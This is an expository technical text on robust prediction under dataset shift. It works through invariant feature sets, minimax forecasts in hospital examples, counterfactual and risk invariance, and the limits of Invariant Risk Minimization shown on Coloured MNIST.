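The sensors at position two were useful even though, according to the device's published causal information, the colour settings should have accounted for all the dependence between positions. Statistical tests rejected this, and Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause such as background light. With hidden common causes, the graph may not determine a single best invariant set. In one of their examples, two invariant sets are compared under the same graph. The first has a risk of 0.20 when the target affects its child strongly and 0.80 when the effect is weak, while the second has a risk of 0.75 in both cases.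 The two sets cannot be merged without losing invariance.

### When the target's mechanism changes

All these guarantees assume that no environment changes how the target arises. Suppose a milder strain of the infection makes only 50% of exposed people ill. The forecast of 0.75 then has a risk of $0.25 + 0.25^2 = 0.3125$ among the exposed, while a forecast of 1/2 has a risk of 0.25. If the strain could make any proportion of exposed people ill, the minimax forecast for them would be 1/2, and exposure would be as useless a predictor as the mark.

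If the marking policy is fixed but the mechanism of the illness can change, the minimax predictor instead drops the cause and keeps the effect. With a fixed flip rate of 0.1, the 0.9/0.1 predictor has a risk of 0.09 for both ill and healthy patients, so its risk is 0.09 however many people fall ill and however exposure affects them. The class includes a hospital where half the patients are ill regardless of exposure, and no predictor does better than 0.09 there. Causes are therefore safer than effects only if the target's mechanism is more stable than those of its effects.

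A fixed mechanism can also be partly unknown. If the training patients received low doses of the infection and the adversary raises the dose tenfold, the mechanism is the same, but the data contain no information about it at that dose. Christiansen and colleagues show that predicting outside the training range then requires an assumption about the shape of the causal function, for example that it continues in a straight line.

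### Unrecorded causes

The mechanism of the target can stay fixed while its relation to the *recorded* causes changes. Suppose exposure makes 90% of unvaccinated people and 40% of vaccinated people ill, and the records omit vaccination. At the training hospital, 30% of the exposed patients are vaccinated, so the share who become ill is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$. At a hospital where all exposed patients are vaccinated, the share is 0.4, and the forecast of 0.75 has a risk of 0.36. If the adversary can choose any vaccination rate, the illness rate among the exposed can be anything from 40% to 90%. This range includes 50%, so the minimax forecast for exposed patients collapses to 1/2, even though the illness rates within the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups have not changed. A recorded proxy for vaccination could recover some of the lost accuracy.

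If vaccinated people in the training data were exposed more often because they took fewer precautions, a new policy on who works with infected patients would change the share of vaccinated people among the exposed, even if the population's vaccination rate stayed the same. Exposure could then change between environments and would share a hidden common cause with the illness. Kühne and colleagues note that in a graph like this, no feature set, not even the parents, is guaranteed to be invariant.

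If the adversary can set the feature according to the hidden variable, the training data may not determine the best coefficient. Christiansen and colleagues construct linear models that differ only in the scale of a hidden variable and produce identical training data. When the adversary sets the feature to a multiple of that variable, the best coefficient differs from model to model, and the true model cannot be identified from the training data. For any coefficient other than the causal one, the risk can be made arbitrarily high by choosing among the models that fit the data.

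### No recorded causes and no protected children

Without exposure and the blood test, the mark is the only feature in the record. The target has no recorded parents and its only child is alterable, so the stable blanket is empty. The graph condition holds because there is no unalterable child that could be downstream of an alterable one. The coin-toss hospital is in the class, and the minimax forecast is again 1/2 for everyone, with a risk of 0.25.

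The same happens whenever the target has no observed causes and the adversary can replace all its children with noise. Fixing the target's mechanism then fixes only how often the target occurs, and that fixed frequency is the first premise of the collapse theorem. If unobserved causes also vary, even the frequency is uncertain.

Many diagnostic problems are close to this case, since symptoms, laboratory values and images are mostly effects of the disease. A useful worst-case guarantee then depends on finding an effect that no policy can alter. The blood test alone would lower the risk from 0.25 to 0.16. On a chest X-ray, the outline of a collapsed lung is a plausible candidate, because it comes from anatomy, while the drain comes from a treatment policy. But both appear as pixels in the same image, so selecting among the recorded features does not separate them.

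## Why invariance and worst-case optimality can come apart

If the only invariant feature set is the empty set, a method that predicts only from invariant feature sets outputs a constant. In the hospital mark example, this constant is minimax. In other problems, a predictor that uses non-invariant features has a much lower worst-case risk, and it can beat the constant in every environment of the class.

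### The cancer game in full

Recall van Ommen's lung cancer example, in which the adversary controls only the policy for prescribing aspirin. Let $Y$ be 1 for patients with cancer, $X$ be 1 for patients who take aspirin, and $Z$ be 1 for patients with chest pain. Half the patients have cancer, and at every hospital

$$P(Z = 1 \mid Y, X) = \begin{cases} 1/2 & \text{if } X = Y, \\ 1 & \text{if } X \neq Y. \end{cases}$$

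Aspirin use and pain are not invariant features, either alone or together. The share of aspirin takers who have cancer depends directly on the hospital's policy for giving aspirin, and so does the relationship between pain and cancer. If a hospital gives everyone aspirin, all its pain-free patients have cancer, and if it gives nobody aspirin, none of them do. Among aspirin takers in pain, the share with cancer can be anything from 0 to 1.

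Still, the aspirin record reveals the diagnosis of every patient without pain. The adversary can avoid such patients only by making $X \neq Y$ for everyone, and then reversing the aspirin record gives the diagnosis. The table shows policies that treat patients with and without cancer symmetrically.

| Share of patients with $X = Y$ | Share without pain | Cancer rate among aspirin takers in pain | Lowest possible risk if the policy is known |
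|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.667 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| 0.586 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second policy makes aspirin uninformative for patients in pain, but it isn't the adversary's best policy, because a third of the patients then have no pain and are easy to diagnose. If the adversary lowers the share with $X = Y$ a little, fewer patients are easy to diagnose, and aspirin becomes only slightly informative for the rest. The adversary's best share is $2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.586$.

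The minimax forecast follows from a similar balance. For a patient in pain, let $p$ be the stated probability that $X \neq Y$. The expected loss is $\tfrac12 p^2$ for a patient with $X = Y$, who has no pain and no loss half the time, and $(1-p)^2$ for a patient with $X \neq Y$. If one of these were larger, the adversary would move patients into that group, so the best $p$ makes them equal:

$$\tfrac12 p^2 = (1-p)^2, \qquad p = 2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.586.$$

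Both sides then equal $3 - 2\sqrt{2} \approx 0.172$, which is the risk under every policy. No predictor has a lower worst-case risk, because 0.172 is the lowest risk possible under the third policy in the table. (Van Ommen's version of the loss adds the squared errors for "cancer" and "no cancer", which doubles the figure.)

Van Ommen proves that a worst policy exists for much more general mechanisms and losses. For strictly proper losses, it has the same balance as before, so for each value of the target, the expected loss is equal for every value of $X$ that the policy uses. Standard software can find the policy by solving a concave maximization problem.

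The worst-case-optimal forecast depends on the loss, even among strictly proper losses. Under logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, the balance condition becomes $\sqrt{1-p} = p$, so $p \approx 0.618$. The worst-case risk is then 0.481 nats, compared with 0.693 for the constant forecast. Under squared loss, this same forecast has a worst-case risk of 0.191, compared with 0.172 for the forecast that is optimal under that loss. In the original example with the mark, the optimal forecast is 1/2 under both losses.

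This predictor uses the frequency of cancer and the mechanism of pain from the training data, but not the training hospital's prescribing policy. Suppose $X = Y$ for 90% of the training patients. An ordinary fit would then forecast only a 0.18 chance that $X \neq Y$ for a patient in pain. Its risk would be 0.08 in training but 0.67 at a hospital where $X$ never equals $Y$.

The guarantee requires an accurate estimate of the pain mechanism. If 10% of patients with $X \neq Y$ were in fact free of pain, the predictor would confidently misdiagnose them. At a hospital where $X$ never equals $Y$, its risk would be 0.254, slightly higher than the constant predictor's. Van Ommen accepts that ignoring both features may work better in practice if the mechanism is hard to learn.

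### When the hospital chooses the test kit

Kühne and colleagues give an even simpler example with the same causal graph. In medical terms, let $Z$ be the result of a test for an illness that half the patients have, and let $X$ be the test kit used. Kit 0 is always right, while kit 1 is wrong with probability $p < 1/2$. Staff may choose the kit for each patient in any way, even after seeing the diagnosis. The stable blanket is again empty.

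A good predictor trusts kit 0 completely. For kit 1 it forecasts $1-p$ after a positive result and $p$ after a negative one. Its risk is

$$P(X = 1)\, p(1-p) \;\leq\; p(1-p) \;<\; \tfrac14.$$

For $p = 0.2$, this predictor's risk is at most 0.16, while the constant predictor's risk is 0.25 at every hospital. If some hospital uses kit 1 for everyone, no predictor can have a risk below $p(1-p)$ there, so this predictor is minimax.

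It forecasts the probability of illness that would be correct if staff chose kits without regard to illness. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* proposed this kind of predictor for general causal graphs. In the cancer game, the same method gives $p = 2/3$ for patients in pain. Its worst-case risk is 0.222, which is lower than the constant's but higher than the minimax forecast's.

The recipe can also do worse than the constant. In another example from Kühne and colleagues, the target $Y$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $X = 1$, $Z$ indicates whether $Y$ is at least 0, and if $X = 0$, $Z$ is a coin toss. The recipe predicts 0 when $X = 0$. When $X = 1$, it predicts −1 or 1/2, depending on $Z$. Its mean squared error in training is 0.25, compared with 0.67 for the constant 0, so it would be chosen over the constant if we selected by training error. But in an environment where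 $X = 1$ exactly when $Y = 0$, its error is 0.75, while the constant's is still 0.67. The guarantee in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* does not cover this case, because its assumptions fail.

In this example, the constant predictor is minimax because the class contains an environment where $X = 0$ for everyone and $Z$ is a coin toss, so neither feature is informative. The test-kit example has the same graph, but its class contains no such environment because even the worse kit gives some information.

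More generally, the graph alone does not determine whether the stable blanket is worst-case optimal. Kühne and colleagues consider every graph in which the adversary can alter one child of the target but not another child downstream of it. For squared loss and a numerical target, they show that each such graph has mechanisms and a class of environments for which some predictor beats the stable blanket in every environment, including those where noise replaces all the alterable children. But every graph also has mechanisms for which the stable blanket is optimal.

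### Counterfactual invariance

One can require the prediction itself to stay the same when an irrelevant part of the input changes, instead of looking for invariant feature sets. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from stress tests, in which a developer makes such a change and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing the comedy actor Adam Sandler with the romance actor Hugh Grant in a film review should not change the predicted star rating.

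Let $G$ be the thing that should not matter, such as the genre of a film or the sex of a patient. Let $X(g)$ be the features that the same case would have had if $G$ had been $g$ and everything else had been the same. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $G$ if, with probability 1,

$$f(X(g)) = f(X(g')) \quad \text{for all } g, g'.$$

Real data contain only one version of each case, so nobody can check this condition directly.

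The idea suits problems where every recorded feature is an effect of the target. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that a predictor based on causal parents is useless there because none of the features are parents. They assume instead that only a hidden common cause of $Y$ and $G$ varies between environments. This much smaller class of shifts allows some effects of the target to remain reliable.

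Veitch and colleagues link counterfactual invariance to worst-case risk through a similar class of environments. All of them share the same causal mechanisms and the same frequency of $Y$, but the association between $Y$ and $G$ may vary. For example, horror films may have better ratings than comedies on one website and worse ratings on another. The association may come from a hidden common cause or from data selection.

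Suppose that $Y$ and $G$ both affect the features but not each other. Let $X^\perp$ be the part of the features that $G$ does not affect. The distribution of $X^\perp$ given $Y$ and the frequency of $Y$ are the same throughout the class, so by Bayes' rule, the mean of $Y$ given $X^\perp$ is too. The counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest risk in training therefore also has the lowest risk among such predictors in every other environment.

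Whether it is minimax among *all* predictors is a separate matter. Veitch and colleagues prove that it is under two further conditions. The first is that the association between $Y$ and $G$ is *purely spurious*, which means

$$Y \perp X \mid X^\perp, G.$$

Once $G$ and $X^\perp$ are known, the other features give no further information about the target. The second condition, *overlap*, is that no value of $G$ determines the target in the training data.

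If $Y$ and $G$ are both yes/no variables, these conditions suffice by the argument from companion environments. Overlap allows the class to contain an environment where $G$ is independent of $Y$. In that environment, $G$ adds no information about $Y$ beyond $X^\perp$, and by pure spuriousness neither do the other features. The invariant predictor is therefore optimal there, and since its risk is the same in every environment, it is minimax. The hospital mark is an example if staff base it only on a billing category $G$ that correlates with illness. In that case $X^\perp$ contains no information, and the minimax forecast is the constant 1/2.

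### A symptom that only ill women have

Without pure spuriousness, requiring invariance can force a predictor to be constant even when worst-case optimality does not. Veitch and colleagues give the example $X = \text{AND}(Y, G)$. Suppose half of all patients are ill ($Y = 1$), and a symptom ($X = 1$) appears in every ill woman and in nobody else. Here $G$ is 1 for women and 0 for men.

An ill woman has $X = 1$, but she would have had $X = 0$ if she had been a man. Counterfactual invariance therefore requires $f(1) = f(0)$, which makes the predictor constant. The best constant is 1/2, with a risk of 0.25. It ignores the symptom, even though at every hospital anyone with the symptom is certainly ill.

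A predictor that forecasts 1 for patients with the symptom and 1/2 for the rest has risk $0.25 - s/8$, where $s$ is the share of ill patients who are women. If the adversary can make all ill patients men, $s$ can be 0, and this predictor and the constant one both have a worst-case risk of 0.25. Both are then minimax, but the constant predictor is dominated because its risk is never lower and is higher in every environment where some women are ill.

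If the share of women among the ill is at least some $s_0 > 0$, the constant is no longer minimax. Let the forecast be 1 with the symptom and $q$ without it. The risk is

$$\tfrac12 (1-s)(1-q)^2 + \tfrac12 q^2,$$

which is highest at $s = s_0$. The best choice there is $q = (1-s_0)/(2-s_0)$, with a worst-case risk of half that amount.

| Smallest share of women among the ill | Forecast without the symptom | Worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of the invariant predictor |
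|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.222 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0.25 |

The same can happen when the features cause the target. Veitch and colleagues consider predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful, with a prediction that must not depend on the reviewer's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review, and the extra detail might cause more readers to find it helpful. An invariant predictor cannot use that detail, because sentiment affects it. In the extreme case where $G$ determines $X$ and $X$ determines $Y$, the invariant predictor is constant, while a predictor that uses $X$ can predict $Y$ without error in every environment.

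Invariance can be desirable for reasons other than accuracy. If $G$ is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to *counterfactual fairness*, which requires treating people the same as if they had belonged to another group. Someone may want this even if it raises the worst-case risk. With this symptom, however, it means withholding a definite diagnosis from the only patients who could receive one.

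### Equal risk and low worst-case risk

The conflict does not depend on the counterfactual definition. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, study *risk invariance*, which requires only that a predictor have the same risk in every environment of the class. They also fix the frequency of $Y$ and let the association between $Y$ and $G$ vary. Let $R_{gy}$ be the expected loss for cases with $G = g$ and $Y = y$. This does not vary between environments, so the overall risk is

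$$\sum_{y} P(y)\,\big[P(G=0 \mid y)\, R_{0y} + P(G=1 \mid y)\, R_{1y}\big].$$

The adversary controls only the weights $P(G \mid y)$. Makar and D'Amour show that if the prediction is independent of $G$ given $Y$, then $R_{0y} = R_{1y}$, so the risk is the same for all weights. Fairness researchers call this independence *separation*.

In the symptom example, risk invariance requires equal losses for ill men and ill women, so $(1-f(0))^2 = (1-f(1))^2$. For forecasts between 0 and 1, this again leaves only constants. The better predictor's risk varies from 0.125, when all the ill are women, to 0.25, when all are men. This variation violates risk invariance but doesn't make the worst case any worse, because the risk never exceeds the constant predictor's.

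Makar and D'Amour avoid this problem by assuming that the target affects the features only through some part $X^*$ that $G$ does not influence, and that $X^*$ can be recovered from the features. The best risk-invariant predictor is then the mean of $Y$ given $X^*$. They find the assumption plausible for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays with $G$ as the patient's sex, since pneumonia looks much the same in men and women, but implausible for diagnosing heart conditions from electrocardiograms with $G$ as age, since the same condition looks very different in a child and an adult. The symptom that only ill women have is an extreme version of the electrocardiogram case.

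### Collapse caused by the training penalty

Enforcing the wrong independence can produce a constant predictor even when a good invariant predictor exists. Veitch and colleagues show that the independence counterfactual invariance implies in the observed data depends on the causal structure. If the target $Y$ causes the features, an invariant prediction must be independent of $G$ given $Y$. If the features cause $Y$ and a hidden common cause links $Y$ to $G$, the prediction must be independent of $G$ without conditioning on $Y$.

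Demanding both is usually too much. Suppose 30% of cases with $G = 1$ and 70% of cases with $G = 0$ have $Y = 1$. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average forecasts for cases with $Y = 1$ and $Y = 0$, which do not depend on $G$ if the first independence holds. The second independence then requires

$$0.3\,m_1 + 0.7\,m_0 = 0.7\,m_1 + 0.3\,m_0,$$

so $m_1 = m_0$. The average forecast is the same whether the target is 1 or 0. Applied to the whole distribution of forecasts, the same calculation shows that the forecast carries no information about the target.

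Veitch and colleagues showed this tension in an experiment on Amazon clothing reviews. They attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the", depending on a random variable $G$, and then selected reviews so that $G$ matched the review score in only 30% of cases. Here the score causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. With this penalty, the share of predicted labels that changed when the endings did fell to 1.4%, and accuracy on data like the training data changed little. The unconditional penalty lowered the share to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of it greatly reduced accuracy.

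Even the right penalty can be too strong. In a second experiment, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. $G$ indicated whether the second sentence contained a negation word such as "not", which is much more common in contradictions. Each combination of label and $G$ formed a group, and a moderate conditional penalty substantially improved accuracy in the worst group. With too strong a penalty, the model gave the same answer to every pair of sentences, making it perfectly invariant but with an accuracy of 0 in the worst group.

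### How often only constants are invariant

Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that the outcome in the symptom example is typical of a large family of models. If every variable has finitely many possible values, then in almost all causal models with a given graph, the counterfactually invariant predictors are exactly those that use only features not downstream of $G$. So if every feature is downstream of $G$, only constant predictors are invariant.

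"Almost all" means that the models with additional invariant predictors fill zero volume in the space of possible discrete models, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. In a discrete model, each variable's noise determines which of finitely many rules the variable follows in responding to its causes. A yes/no feature with $G$ as its only cause has four possible rules: always 0, always 1, copy $G$, or reverse $G$. Each model is a point in the space, given by a list of probabilities for the combinations of rules.

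The proof takes a predictor $f$ that depends on some feature downstream of $G$. For $f$ to be invariant, the combinations of rules under which changing $G$ changes the prediction must have total probability 0. This is a polynomial equation in the probabilities, so it holds either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. It fails in some model where changing $G$ switches the feature between two values for which $f$ gives different predictions, so it holds only on a set of zero volume. There are finitely many predictors between finite sets, so the set of models in which at least one such predictor is invariant also has zero volume.

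So an arbitrarily small influence of $G$ rules out exact invariance, although it may hardly affect the worst-case risk. Take the blood test from the previous section, which is wrong for 20% of patients, and suppose a clerical fault makes one result in a hundred copy the patient's sex. If the test is the only feature, every counterfactually invariant predictor is now constant, with a risk of at least 0.25. But the adversary can use this fault to raise the error rate to at most 20.8%, where forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 have a risk of 0.165, up from 0.16. Using the test therefore still gives a lower worst-case risk than any invariant predictor.

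Risk invariance is also much easier to achieve than counterfactual invariance. When the target and $G$ are both binary, it requires only two equations to hold, $R_{01} = R_{11}$ and $R_{00} = R_{10}$. If the features can take four or more values, a predictor is defined by at least four numbers, so the two equations leave at least two degrees of freedom. Constant predictors take up only one of these, so except in special cases, some non-constant predictors also have equal risk in every environment.

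Fawkes and Evans identify a second gap, between independence and invariance. Suppose a feature equals $G$ when a fair coin lands heads and the reverse of $G$ when it lands tails. The feature is independent of $G$, but changing $G$ would always change the feature. They prove that no set of independences limits how often a yes/no prediction would change if $G$ changed. A model that passes independence tests may therefore fail every stress test.

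The gap between conditional independence and counterfactual invariance does not matter for worst-case risk, which depends only on the distribution of predictions and targets. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness to changes in where data come from, still uses the conditional independence that Veitch and colleagues derived. The argument is that if predictions are independent of the data's source given the target, their distribution depends only on the model's accuracy for each target value and on how often each value occurs. This requires those frequencies to stay fixed but does not require counterfactual invariance.

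The consequences for counterfactual fairness are more serious. Many researchers have argued that almost everything recorded about a person depends on attributes such as race and sex. Fawkes and Evans conclude that, if this is true, constant predictors may be the only counterfactually fair ones.

### Text, images and measurements

The theorem can formally apply to text and images, because texts of limited length and digital images have finitely many possible values. If $G$ can affect every word or pixel, almost all models, in Fawkes and Evans's sense, allow only constant invariant predictors.

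But nobody draws real mechanisms at random from the space of all models, and some exclude certain influences exactly. In the experiment with Amazon reviews, $G$ changed only the endings of a few words. A predictor that strips the endings is exactly invariant and can still use the rest of the review. The model of this experiment belongs to the zero-volume set because the experimenters built it that way. Jiang and Veitch make a comparable assumption, which they call non-trivial, that one can change the object in a photograph without changing the background. The theorem doesn't rule out this assumption, but it shows that the assumption has to come from knowledge of how the images arise.

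How the data is divided into variables also matters. If the endings are one variable in the graph and the rest of the review is another, with no arrow from $G$ to the rest, the theorem allows any function of the rest. If the whole text is a single variable, that variable is downstream of $G$, and typically only constants are invariant.

Fawkes and Evans leave open which models with continuous variables have useful invariant predictors. Linear models often do. Kühne and colleagues give an example that one can read as two instruments with a shared calibration error $\delta$:

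$$X_1 = Y + N_1 + \delta, \qquad X_2 = N_2 + \delta,$$

where $Y$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Both readings depend on $\delta$, but their difference $X_1 - X_2 = Y + N_1 - N_2$ does not. The predictor $(X_1 - X_2)/3$ has a risk of 2/3 for every $\delta$, against 1 for the constant 0. Whenever a single number shifts two or more features additively, some linear combination of them cancels the shift.

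The second instrument measures only the calibration error, so by itself it contains no information about the target. The stable blanket is empty, so a method that selects feature sets would predict 0. If $\delta$ can take any value and nothing else changes, this prediction has a worst-case risk of 1, while another predictor can achieve 2/3.

The invariant combination fails, however, if a hospital replaces the first instrument with one that produces only noise. The errors no longer cancel, and the predictor's risk becomes $1 + (2 + \delta^2)/9$, which is always higher than the constant's and reaches 2.2 at $\delta = 3$. Because the predictor has the same risk at every hospital where both instruments work, data from any number of those hospitals would not reveal this failure.

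## Learning invariance from several training environments

The stable blanket requires a causal graph, and counterfactual invariance requires knowing which part of the input should not matter. Often nobody knows either. For example, a causal graph over the pixels of an image makes little sense because pixels do not cause one another. But training data often come from several sources, and we should distrust relationships that differ between them.

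*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, because most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels in deserts. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the background is unreliable, but pooling and shuffling the photographs removes this evidence.

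### The two-level problem

A *representation* $\Phi$ turns the features into a summary, and a function $w$ turns the summary into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result invariant if one and the same $w$ is the best possible in every environment. Under squared loss the best prediction from a summary is the mean of the target, so the condition is that $\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h]$ is the same in every environment where the value $h$ occurs. Among the representations that pass, *invariant risk minimization* (IRM) picks the one with the lowest total training risk:

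$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The problem has two levels because each constraint is itself a minimization. $\Phi$ can be any function of the features, not just a subset of them as in a search over feature sets. For example, it can be the difference between two instruments' readings, which cancelled their shared calibration error in the previous section.

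A constant can also satisfy the constraint. If $\Phi$ gives every patient the same value, $w$ can output only a single prediction, and the best one is the mean of $Y$. When that mean is the same in every environment, the constant is optimal in all of them. IRM then outputs the constant unless another invariant representation has a lower training risk.

### The mark and the exposure

Suppose the two training hospitals have flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and the mark is the only feature. A marked patient is ill with probability 0.9 at the first hospital and 0.8 at the second, so if a representation distinguishes the two values of the mark, no single forecast for marked patients is best at both hospitals. The only invariant predictor is therefore the constant 1/2, with a risk of 0.25. Least squares on the pooled records would forecast 0.85 for marked patients and 0.15 for unmarked ones, with an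 average training risk of 0.1275.

The constant predictor is minimax if future hospitals may have any flip rate. If their flip rates never exceed 0.2, however, the minimax risk is 0.16, and the constant's risk is much higher than necessary. IRM has no setting for how far future hospitals may differ from the training ones. With unlimited data, it excludes the mark even if the flip rates at two training hospitals differ by only one percentage point, just as it would for a complete reversal.

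Suppose the data also include exposure $C$, and 75% of exposed and 25% of unexposed patients are ill. A representation groups the four combinations of exposure and mark. Grouping by exposure keeps the illness rates at 0.75 and 0.25 in both hospitals. Every other grouping that passes the invariance test gives a forecast of 1/2 for everyone. Grouping by exposure has the lower training risk, 0.1875 against 0.25, so IRM selects $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C]$, which is the minimax predictor when the marking policy can change without limit.

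Arjovsky and colleagues define the environment class for which this kind of solution is worst-case optimal. It contains the result of every intervention that keeps the causal graph free of cycles, leaves the mean of the target given its parents unchanged, and keeps the target's variance given its parents within a finite range. The adversary may therefore replace the mechanism of every feature, including the target's children, and may make the target noisier, up to a limit. They state that, over this class, a predictor is invariant exactly when it has the lowest worst-case risk, and exactly when it is the mean of the target given its causal parents. (Other predictors can tie in the worst case, as in the earlier example with illness rates of 90% and 40%.) If the target has no recorded parents, the solution is a constant.

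The training environments are only a small part of that class, so invariance across them need not extend to the rest. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does extend in a linear model where the features are a linear mixture of stable and unstable hidden variables. With $d$ features and a representation that keeps $r$ dimensions, the theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ environments, none of them redundant in a technical sense. For ten features and five dimensions, that means at least eight environments.

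Minimizing the largest risk over the training environments can still produce a predictor that relies on an effect of the target. In an example from "Invariant Risk Minimization", $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in $X_2$ always has variance 1. The best linear predictor gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Minimizing the larger risk amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the two risks, so the weight on $X_2$ stays high. IRM sets this weight to zero because only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficients in both environments.

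### The gradient penalty

Solving the two-level problem directly is hard. The practical version, known as IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ itself be the prediction and checks whether multiplying all predictions by a common factor $w$ would lower the risk anywhere:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

If the derivative is zero in every environment, no rescaling helps in any of them. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a more obvious penalty, the distance between the best $w$ in each environment, is discontinuous at the solution they want. As $\Phi$ gives an unstable feature less weight, the best $w$ grows to compensate, until the weight reaches zero and no $w$ can recover the feature.

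Suppose a predictor uses only the mark and forecasts $1/2 \pm t$. If the target and forecasts are measured as deviations from 1/2, the derivative in the penalty is $2t^2 - t(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is zero at $t = 0$ and at $t = (1-2\varepsilon)/2$. The second solution is 0.4 at one hospital and 0.3 at the other, so only $t = 0$ removes the penalty at both.

For two hospitals with flip rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the best predictor becomes nearly constant once $\lambda$ exceeds about $1/(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)^2$. With flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, this threshold is about 100. Just below it, the best forecasts are still about 0.84 and 0.16. Just above it, they jump to within one percentage point of 1/2. With flip rates of 0.10 and 0.11, the threshold is about 10,000. A finite penalty therefore tolerates small differences between hospitals, but the forecasts change abruptly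 at the threshold, whereas under a cap on the flip rate they moved gradually toward 1/2.

The penalty is also zero for a predictor that outputs zero for everyone, which is not invariant. Its derivative is always zero, even if the mean of the target is not. If 20% of patients are ill and the target is coded as 0 or 1, predicting a probability of 0 for every patient incurs no penalty, although the best constant is 0.2. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the risk term to exclude this solution.

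### Coloured MNIST

The best-known demonstration of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then reversed each label with probability 0.25. They coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, but used the wrong colour for 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

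This example has the same structure as the hospital example but uses images. The digit corresponds to exposure and predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. The colour corresponds to the mark, and it predicts the label better than the digit does in training but is badly misleading in the test.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
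|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRM had almost recovered the performance of a network that never saw the colours, but its comparison with pooled training favoured it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky's team chose IRM's settings partly by their accuracy in the test environment, and set those for pooled training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random for both methods, IRM still had a much lower test loss. However, the IRM run that best met the IRM objective on the training data did notably worse in the test environment than a constant prediction.

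### A zero penalty without invariance

Kamath and colleagues also found a version of this problem in which the penalty fails even with unlimited data. In the hospital example, 90% of exposed and 10% of unexposed patients would be ill, and the training hospitals would have flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. Exposure is now both the more accurate predictor and the stable one. The table lists Kamath and colleagues' predictors, with losses on the same scale as before.

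| Predictor | Forecast, exposed and marked | Forecast, exposed and unmarked | Risk at flip rate 0.2 | Risk at 0.25 | Risk at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.15 |
| Exposure alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.09 |
| Lowest training risk with zero penalty | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.084 | 0.19 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

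The predictor with zero penalty relies on the mark more than pooled least squares does, and it performs worse when the marks reverse. As $\lambda$ increases, the solution moves from the first row towards the third.

A zero derivative is a much weaker condition than invariance, because it requires only that scaling all the forecasts up or down together would not help, not that each forecast is correct by itself. Let $a$ and $b$ be twice the forecast's deviation from 1/2 for exposed patients with and without a mark, respectively, with the signs reversed for unexposed patients. The zero-derivative condition at a hospital is one equation in $a$ and $b$ whose terms are linear in the flip rate. If it holds at two flip rates, it holds at all of them, so additional hospitals add no constraint.

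Two such equations can have four solutions. One is the constant, one is exposure alone, and the other two satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = 1$ and $a + b = 1/(1-2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of patients whose exposure does not match their illness. The last two exist only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146. The corresponding share in Coloured MNIST, the original demonstration, is 0.25, so they do not exist there.

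Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a coloured-digit version of the failing case. IRM and pooled training did about equally well in the test, and under either method, a run chosen by its training objective performed roughly as well as a constant predictor. The failure was milder than the exact solutions imply, but it became clearer when the network processed colour and digit separately.

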